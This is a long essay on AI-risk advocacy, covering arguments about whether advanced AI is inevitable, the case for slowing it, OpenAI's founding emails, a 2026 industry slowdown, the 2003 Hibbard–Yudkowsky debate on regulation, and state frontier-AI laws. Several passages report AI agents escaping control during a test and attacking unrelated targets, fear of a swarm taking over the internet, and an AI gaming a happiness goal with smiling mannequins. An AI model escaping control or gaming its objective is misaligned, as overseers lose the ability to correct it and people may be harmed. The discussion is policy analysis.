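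People who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about others. Clearer Thinking examined 16 concerns about AI and found that all were positively correlated, and that a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in answers. A parent who is anxious about chatbots is therefore probably more open than average to hearing about larger risks. The correlation doesn't show, however, that talking about one harm makes people worry about another.

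Even an honest campaign could win laws that do nothing to prevent catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, and that the industry could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They hope instead for what they call "policy demand", in which many separate complaints push legislators towards general rules. A law passed after a suicide could require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help with more dangerous systems. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy, though they call the comparison an analogy and not a prediction.

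Campaigners need to ask for specific rules from the start, because much depends on the details of such a law. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals little about whether a more capable system would escape. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a law that covered only products on sale might not have applied to them. Participants in the first round of Engagious' research supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The firm's recommended rules include a way to switch AI off in a crisis and a duty to report dangerous incidents. Anyone who accepts MIRI's argument would still consider these measures insufficient.

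The third worry is that AI could become one party's issue, and the other party would then oppose regulation on principle. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* points out that people who think a group is being harmed unfairly tend to support politicians who promise to stop the harm, so a party could gain by adopting the cause. The Seismic Foundation's choice of audience adds to the risk because World Guardians lean progressive.

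Campaigners have responded by recruiting from both the left and the right. Curi (2026) reports in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, agreed to appear with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon at their September event. That may protect the issue from partisanship for a while, but Bannon does not control how Republicans in Congress vote, and figures in the White House already accuse the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism".

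Ordinary conservatives may be easier to win over than the White House. Those in Engagious' groups distrusted bureaucracy and disliked the idea of "more regulation", but they grudgingly accepted specific rules. Some of the men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China carried on, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

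## Will advanced AI spread whether or not anyone promotes it?

People who write books about extinction or pay for advertisements about jobs believe persuasion can change what happens with AI. A common reply is that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone says. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Eight months later, he asked the whole industry to slow down. The statements are consistent if advanced AI is certain to arrive but people can still affect when.

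### Three claims about arrival

The strictest form of the inevitability claim is that advanced AI will arrive on a fixed date, whatever anyone says about it. A weaker form is that it will certainly arrive, but publicity can hasten or delay it. People who reject both forms think humanity can prevent advanced AI, at least for as long as people want to.

| Claim | What outreach can change | Whom it makes sense to address |
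|---|---|---|
| The date is fixed | How well people prepare | Safety researchers; officials who plan for emergencies |
| AI will arrive, but publicity can move the date | Preparation, and the date in either direction | People who could slow the work, provided the message doesn't recruit more builders |
| Humanity can prevent AI | Whether it arrives at all | Governments, and voters who can press them for a ban |

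If advanced AI will arrive on a fixed date, publicity can neither hasten nor delay it. A campaigner who believes this has no reason to fear that a vivid warning will inspire someone to build AI, but also no reason to ask for a moratorium. Publicity could then help only with preparation, such as more alignment research or better defences against cyberattacks.

Anna Salamon, then a new researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued for preparation in *Shaping the intelligence explosion* at the 2009 Singularity Summit. She said nobody knew what year AI would begin to improve itself rapidly. She thought people could not control that process once it had started, but could choose beforehand what kind of AI would start it. She suggested work on moral psychology and on the theory of how to build a mind whose behaviour its designers can predict. This work would be worth doing even if nobody could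 change when rapid self-improvement began.

Few advocates of advanced AI consistently believe that its arrival date is fixed. Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list existed to hasten the Singularity, which makes sense only if people can change the date. Someone who promotes AI and then tells critics that it would have come just as soon anyway relies on two incompatible claims.

It is more reasonable to think that publicity could still help delay AI but no longer hastens it much, because everyone who might build or fund it has already heard of it. This is a version of the second claim in which the hastening effect is almost zero.

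### When a campaign is worth running

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose advanced AI is *T* months away. A campaign brings it forward by *h* months, because some of the people it reaches decide to build or invest. It also wins *d* months of delay, and it raises the amount of useful safety work done each month by a fraction *g*. The total preparation before AI arrives, counted in months of work at the present rate, is then:

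(T − h + d)(1 + g)

Without the campaign the total would be *T*, so the campaign is worth running if it produces more than that.

Suppose advanced AI is 60 months away, and the campaign hastens it by six months and delays it by two, leaving 56 months. If monthly safety work rises by 5%, the total by then equals 58.8 months of work at the original rate, which is worse than having no campaign. If it rises by 10%, the total equals 61.6 months of work, which is better. The campaign breaks even at a rise of a little over 7%.

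Now suppose most potential builders already know about AI, so the campaign hastens advanced AI by only one month, while a stronger law delays it by three. That leaves 62 months to prepare, and the campaign is worth running even if nobody does any extra safety work.

If the first claim is true, *h* and *d* are both zero, so any increase in safety work is enough. If the third is true, *d* could be very large. A 1% chance of a 50-year halt amounts to an average delay of six months, which would cancel out the hastening in the first example. This helps explain why MIRI pursues a worldwide halt that it considers very unlikely.

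The sum leaves out the cost of the campaign and counts delay only as a benefit. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases would subtract something for each month that patients wait.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument that technological progress follows its own course. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote that technology feeds on itself because people use each generation of tools to make the next. In his account, any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but engineers then find another and the overall trend continues.

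His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the mechanical devices used in the 1890 US census. For each, he calculated how much computing speed $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued across five technologies, most recently integrated circuits, and through two world wars and the Great Depression, so it seems unlikely to depend on what a few enthusiasts write.

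The appendix to his later book sets out a simple model (*Singularity is Near Appendix*, or *Singularity is Near Appendix* in its online copy). The speed of computation, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge, W, and knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of computation:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so that:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge therefore grows exponentially. Kurzweil expects this trend to produce an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and the Singularity by 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes him as writing in 2001 that "we would have to repeal capitalism" and all economic competition to stop the progression.

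But the model does not show that the date is fixed. The constant c₂ covers everything that affects how well people turn computing power into knowledge, including how many people do research and what the law allows. If new rules halved c₂, knowledge would still grow exponentially but would take twice as long to double. Kurzweil's chart measures the price of computing. Cheaper computing makes advanced AI easier to build, but somebody still has to choose to train it.

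Kurzweil's argument can even help people who want to warn the public. He disagreed with the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up some dangerous technologies, but in debates he usually ended up defending Joy against experts who thought the dangers were a century away. He did so because he expected a century's worth of progress at the 2001 rate to take only 25 years.

### Competition and copying

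The competitive pressure that lab employees described in their open letter is a stronger argument for inevitability than a curve. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, said it would probably be good to slow AI down if there were an elegant way. But in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that commercial and geopolitical rivalries between companies and countries were drowning out concern for the human species. Companies were also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities, so he considered some future progress already locked in.

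Copying also helps advanced AI spread. Yudkowsky has argued that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He therefore expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. If a company lets anyone download its model, its rivals don't have to repeat the work.

In October 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". The programmer Simon Willison has reproduced the email. GPT-3 was then only about two years old. Altman also thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. So he expected competitors to catch up, but still believed that one company's decision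 could affect how many of them there were.

A lag of a year or two is a good reason to doubt that any single company can prevent advanced AI by stopping. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the major governments could prevent it together, since they could restrict chips and training runs for everyone.

### Grace's case for slowing AI

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the habit of dismissing the idea of slowing down AI development. She complained that people worried about extinction had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, and then called it unrealistic to ask others not to build a dangerous one. She thought both plans should be held to the same standard of ambition.

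She quotes a version of the inevitability claim from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He conjectured, without giving a date, that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, unless research effectively stops.

Grace's first argument is that economic forces don't push anyone to build a machine that will probably kill its owner. People everywhere avoid eating sand, without needing a treaty, because they know it would do them no good. If AI is equally bad for whoever builds it, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop most builders. But many builders expect to survive and grow rich, and they would have to change their minds first.

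Grace also questioned the comparison with an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both players build. She then added a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, in which case both players lose ten units. The table shows one player's average result.

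| | The rival builds | The rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If both believe the other will hold back, neither has a reason to build.

If the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone yields 9 − 20*p* on average, which beats doing nothing only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival is building anyway, joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90%. Grace stressed that all her numbers were made up, and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of a research project. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone would beat doing nothing only if *p* were below about 8%. She reported that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%.

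This matters for outreach because telling people that advanced AI will inevitably spread can help make it spread. In the middle range, a player who hears that rivals will certainly build has a reason to build too, while one who hears that rivals would stop if everyone else did has a reason to negotiate.

Grace thought even a delay of a year or two could be valuable, because research would continue and politics might change. She pointed out how quickly people changed their minds in February 2020, when the coronavirus was spreading. She also guessed that persuading the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted having little evidence for it.

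Some AI safety researchers object that computing power could build up unused during a slowdown, so that progress would jump when the slowdown ended. Grace listed a similar worry and did not claim to have settled it. She concluded only that slowing AI was probably a good idea and deserved serious thought.

### Technologies that societies held back

Grace listed about ten kinds of valuable technology that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning and genetically modified food. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes her colleagues' search for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of these cases.

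The largest example is geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It could bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have nonetheless blocked even small experiments, and opponents then cite the lack of evidence that it is safe.

Nuclear power spread around the world, but Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies built fewer plants, so they also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

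The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. AI Impacts thinks one reason is that regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something good.

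These cases are strong evidence that people don't always build whatever would be profitable, but weaker evidence that humanity could prevent advanced AI. Nuclear power shows that a country can hold back a technology while its neighbours carry on. One country's restraint may be good enough if each extra plant adds a little risk, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. A data centre that trains a dangerous model can also be hard to tell apart from one that updates a search engine.

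AI Impacts' biggest doubt about the comparison with AI concerns who would have profited. Much of the benefit of geoengineering or nuclear power would have gone to the public, so no company had a strong reason to fight for either. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the money from AI themselves. The researchers also looked for cases of restraint and did not count the cases where it failed. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen further cases, from airships to land mines, but says nobody on the project has investigated them.

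The history of geoengineering also shows that publicity can speed up a technology. Researchers avoided the subject for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

### Do warnings attract builders?

Some critics accuse Yudkowsky of doing the same for AI. They think his warnings mostly made people excited about the technology and helped bring about the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Statements by the companies' founders support part of this.

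Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 Summit about using neuroscience to build general AI (DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* links to the talk). He was therefore already planning to build it, and the Summit could offer him contacts and a sympathetic audience. Another co-founder, Shane Legg, told TIME that he used to tell job applicants how soon human-level AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. Many found this "completely bonkers", but he used the warning to find recruits who were comfortable with the idea. Legg himself had been thinking about the subject since the early 2000s or before, so later warnings cannot have first drawn him to it.

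The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he would prefer someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email is among the court exhibits collected on Tech Emails. Both men had read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI, and both met Bostrom that year, according to a commenter on *OpenAI email archives*.

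A month later Altman proposed holding back a public letter on AI regulation until the new lab was under way. He could then release it as someone who was building AI and had thought about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied "Agree on all", in the exchange published as Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later told Musk they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one based on control of human-level AI.

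OpenAI's founders were motivated by excitement as well as fear. Altman has since written that they thought human-level AI could be the most important technology in history and "were excited to try to make our mark". An ambitious person could have reached that view without reading any warnings about AI.

The emails suggest that a warning is most likely to lead someone to build AI when it comes with the claim that AI is inevitable. A reader who believes that AI is dangerous and that nobody can stop it may well conclude, as Altman did, that a responsible person should build it first. If Altman had thought a ban was possible, the same fear might have led him to campaign for one.

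Nobody knows how much sooner AI will arrive because of OpenAI. Google already owned DeepMind when OpenAI was founded, and some people who worry about AI prefer OpenAI's founders to companies that had never considered the risks. Still, it would be surprising if *h* had been zero in 2015, when the field was small and a few dozen talented people could start a leading lab. *h* is probably much smaller now for a campaign aimed at ordinary voters, since they are unlikely to start one.

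### The slowdown of 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) bears on the second claim. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to help build its successors, and OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier lab with much the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research.

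Amodei still believed that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then so simple that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, safety research is more useful in some months than in others, and the illustration above needs adjusting. Suppose a month of safety research in 2023 was worth a third of a month now. A campaign that brought AI forward by six months then, and wins two months of delay now, would break even.

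That argument is convenient for a company that spent the intervening years building more capable models, and it applies only to alignment research. Governments could have used the time since 2023 to negotiate a treaty or learn how to track chips, neither of which required better models.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. In addition to its six-week delay in November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, much shorter than the 60–90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

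In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such waits would gain. Lifland assumed that companies would apply them to every improved model while AI was advancing fastest.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
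| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Anthropic's six-week delay to the first stage of training gained only two or three days in his model, though he thought that was a slight underestimate. A company can keep doing research while it waits to start a training run, so pausing one part of its work may delay the result by much less than the length of the pause.

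The pauses do not show that advanced AI will arrive later, because rivals carried on and the company that paused may catch up. They also do not show that outreach changed when it will arrive, since the escaped agents had already frightened the companies.

Amodei himself does not accept the third claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also admitted that Anthropic speeds up the whole field when it is ahead of its rivals. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

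In September, neither of the two governments that would have to make such a deal was interested. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China and insisted that it must not overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

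Trump's refusal makes a slowdown less likely while he is president, but it is weak evidence that AI is inevitable. He had the power to choose differently, and a later president could do so. The White House also agreed that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of a treaty but would be useful to anyone trying to negotiate one.

His remark should also worry campaigners because a head of state who hears that AI will be immensely powerful may conclude, as OpenAI's founders did, that his own side should build it first. Unlike most voters, he would be able to act on that conclusion.

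## Can a small, insulated group secure a safe outcome?

Advocates disagree about whether making advanced AI safe requires public involvement. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in May 2003 on the SL4 mailing list.

### Hibbard's case for politics

Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he wrote software for displaying scientific data. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) responded to the design for a benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and quoted two of Yudkowsky's remarks about government from that work. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone asked Congress to regulate AI, the final rules would be "completely unworkable". He also thought regulation unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI.

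Hibbard replied that wealthy organisations, not the researchers, would be in charge. Individuals would have the breakthrough ideas, but these organisations would soon get hold of them, because researchers publish their work, sell it or do it for an employer. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, whose owners would decide what the AIs valued. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

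He thought only a strong public movement could push governments into making these organisations protect everyone's interests. He wanted rules like those that stop companies from polluting or selling dangerous cars, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce them. He also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, so a company could define the words to suit itself and still comply.

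Much of this describes the present industry well. Almost twenty years before ChatGPT, Hibbard predicted that the dangerous AIs would be the ones that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the next day. He agreed that good intentions were not enough, but said that governments' good intentions and competence were not enough either. Few people want to destroy the world, so he was more afraid that somebody would do it by accident. He also worried that large computers might let people who did not understand intelligence produce an AI by brute force.

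He therefore saw little for voters to decide. He thought the hard part was giving an AI any chosen set of values, and that anyone who could do that could also give it values that fairly represented the whole species. Without that ability, people would get an AI that ignored their wishes, so those who fought over its values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

He also doubted that regulators could help. He could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to write the same guidelines themselves. He saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it.

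This reply assumes that anyone skilled enough to align an AI will also want to be fair. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that someone with that skill would use it for something "small and mean". But skilled scientists have often built weapons for brutal governments, and a company that solved alignment could align its AI with its shareholders. Hibbard's question about whose values an AI should have would become more pressing if researchers solved the technical problem.

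Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions about AI that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected all of them. Hibbard responded to each the next day.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's response |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; an intelligent system understands the long-term effects of what it does |
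| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but nobody can keep essential ones secret from powerful organisations |
| No AI will rapidly improve itself, and there will be no "first" AI | He never claimed this, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve |
| It is easy to give an AI any morality you like | He never said that building a safe AI was easy |
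| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | They already regulate nuclear plants; regulating AI won't be simple, but AI will be unsafe without it |
| People have conflicting interests in how builders set up an AI, and officials can understand those settings | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

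Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, thought the main disagreement was about speed. In a "hard takeoff", an AI improves itself so quickly that governments have no time to react, and the outcome depends on the people who built it. If progress is gradual, regulators and outside reviewers have a chance to help. Goertzel expected a speed somewhere in between, which did not reassure him much.

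Hibbard thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that the Singularity would follow years or decades later. He didn't want to regulate AI research yet, because rules would only hinder it. But he expected that once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, voters would be frightened and politicians would act.

So far his forecast has held up well. ChatGPT appeared nineteen years later, and legislators took up AI safety soon afterwards. But the period of fast progress may still be ahead, since the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Yudkowsky's argument would regain much of its force if that happened within months.

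### The challenge to name a regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter had yet met the challenge.

Hibbard replied three days later. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. His rule covered any machine that could learn and perform at least 10^15 mathematical operations per second. The rule allowed such a machine only one initial goal, human happiness. The machine would recognise happiness using software that experts in human behaviour had trained on faces, voices and body language.

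He offered two ways to enforce this. Under the stricter one, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under the other, the government would also license private projects and put inspectors in their design teams, and designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying.

To catch illegal projects, police would cultivate informers, since any ambitious project involves many people who may take bribes or fall out with one another. Hibbard also noted that chips, though widespread, are made in relatively few places. Manufacturers could therefore design powerful chips to shut down if used in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Treaties and an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear technology, would deal with other countries.

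Yudkowsky objected most strongly to the goal. He pointed out that an AI that pursued happy expressions could achieve them by drugging everyone, or by making quintillions of tiny smiling mannequins. It would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people. He took Hibbard's proposal as an example of what confident amateurs would put into law. "Democracy has known bugs," he wrote, adding that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

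Hibbard answered that any truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness involves family, freedom and meaningful work. He said that the happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This does not meet the objection, because a machine may know that a mannequin isn't a person and still make mannequins if its training rewarded only the smile.

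Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in that exchange, but his objection applies to only one part of the rule. Governments can restrict computing power or send in inspectors without telling an AI what to value. Yudkowsky's own 2023 proposal relied on controls over computer clusters and chips. He wanted a moratorium rather than licensing, but he had come to support much the same means of enforcement that Hibbard had suggested twenty years earlier.

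Some of the resistance to Hibbard came from a low opinion of voters. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. But voters would only have to choose representatives, who can hire experts to write the technical rules. Hibbard pointed out that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. He said everyone would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

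### The laws in California and Illinois

Two American states have since shown that legislators can write specific, enforceable rules about AI catastrophes. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law, SB 315, that July. The table compares both laws with Hibbard's draft. It uses the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the summary of SB 315 in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

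| | Hibbard's draft | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A learning machine capable of 10^15 operations per second | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The audit duty applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Make human happiness the AI's only initial goal | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
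| Who checks | Government inspectors, some of them inside the project | State officials, using companies' reports and information from whistleblowers | Independent auditors, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | None stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |

Hibbard's idea of using computing power as the trigger is still in use, but his threshold is out of date. A machine running exactly at his limit would need more than 3,000 years to train a model large enough to fall under the Californian law.

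California's definition of catastrophic risk covers some of what Yudkowsky and Hibbard were worried about. It includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

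The Californian law adopted key parts of a report by an expert working group, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Unions, civil society groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry associations opposed it or wanted changes, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Illinois House passed the audit bill unanimously, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026).

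Yudkowsky's prediction of unworkable rules has therefore failed in the states, but he was writing about Congress, which has hardly tested it. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). State laws can still have a wide effect. New York has a similar law, and Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market.

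These laws may be workable partly because they require so little. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, and an Anthropic official said it formalised several measures leading labs already follow voluntarily, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, which gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague. The largest possible fine is no more than 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue. California's law does not ban any model, however dangerous. It also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, although Hibbard worried about governments as much as companies.

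Yudkowsky's challenge also required that the regulation improve the chances of a safe outcome, and nobody can yet show that these laws do. They probably help a little, because an auditor or a protected whistleblower may tell officials about a danger that a company would have kept secret.

### Hibbard's later objections

Yudkowsky later proposed Collective Volition, in which a powerful program without a mind of its own would work out what humanity as a whole would want, and the result would guide a superintelligence. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered this an improvement because it removed some undefined terms. But the proposal still recommended ignoring politics over the design of AI, so he concluded that the institute meant to build AI before anyone else did.

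He doubted that it could. It would have to beat Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government, all of which had far more money. If it won anyway, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they carried on or published their work. He said officials had treated George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, this way after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The program might also fail to find anything that humanity agreed on and so decide not to create a superintelligence, which would not stop other people from creating one.

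Hibbard was right about the competition. Large companies built today's leading models, and the institute eventually turned from research to persuading the public.

In May 2006, Hibbard noticed that none of the speakers at the upcoming Singularity Summit seemed likely to argue for regulating AI. One speaker, Bill McKibben, wanted to ban radical new technologies completely, and another, Ray Kurzweil, doubted that any purely technical strategy could contain a greater intelligence. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) suggested inviting James Hughes to argue for regulation. Hibbard said he wasn't trying to convert anyone and only wanted the audience to hear the argument.

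He also asked, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would enforce its design without governments.

Inventing a safe design does not stop other people from using an unsafe one. A small group could try to persuade every other builder not to. If that failed, it would have to get governments to restrain them or have its own AI do so, which would be very like a coup. Yudkowsky now chooses the political route, which is a large concession to Hibbard.

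In *Open Source AI*, a later workshop paper, Hibbard argued that AI designs should be public. He saw AI designers as agents of humanity, just as elected officials are agents of voters. Agents are tempted to serve themselves, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Publication would also let many people search for mistakes, which might be needed even if someone claimed to have proved an AI friendly, since mathematical proofs often contain errors. Hibbard had published the code of his own visualisation software in 1989 and found its users surprisingly generous, though he accepted that this was only an anecdote.

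He saw that malicious or incompetent people could also use a published design. He answered that well-meaning and competent people would stay ahead of them and that their AIs would keep the dangerous ones in check. This is the weakest part of his case, because a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only an AI that is good enough, not the best one in the world.

His comparison with nuclear weapons is more persuasive. He thought nuclear secrecy had arguably benefited humanity, because the elites who control the weapons have good reasons not to use them. But an elite with a secret superintelligence could use it to become richer and more powerful without destroying anything it wanted to keep. This is an argument for letting someone outside the elite inspect the work, though not necessarily for publishing it. California took a middle course, in which companies report critical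 incidents to the state, and the state keeps the reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries.

### How a closed group judges its own work

Outsiders can also catch mistakes that a group has stopped noticing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, discussed this problem when he explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI would be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and suitably experienced people had checked that argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice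 still discover that a proof of security was wrong or relied on a poor definition of security.

He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. The same worry would apply to a government that launched a superintelligence on an untested theory, so it is a stronger argument for experiments than for democracy. A reader replied in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* that even the most dedicated team might fail, but that not trying to build a Friendly AI would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly one.

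Karnofsky's complaints about the institute's habits bear more directly on insulation, because a group with those habits could stay wrong for a long time. He found few impressive people who had endorsed its specific views. He thought it had passed up chances to test itself, for instance by making a harmless invention that somebody would pay for. Its supporters seemed to believe, without much evidence, that they reasoned better than other people. He suspected that they therefore blamed disagreement on their critics' poor reasoning, and mostly hired and listened to people who already shared their views.

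The institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Karnofsky regarded this as a major failure of hiring or internal controls. It is a reason to worry about the institute's plan to take charge of a technology as dangerous as advanced AI.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he added that the institute was making comprehensive changes. Outside criticism evidently helped, but it came from an organisation that advised donors, which the institute could not easily ignore.

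Other readers worried about secrecy. In the thread on Karnofsky's objection, Yudkowsky wished that non-specialists would stop discussing a speculative branch of decision theory (the study of how agents should choose). He thought the discussion was unproductive and made the field sound bad. Another commenter objected that the theory would affect how a superintelligence behaved, so a whole academic community should study it, rather than "an isolated team, with all the vulnerability to group think that entails".

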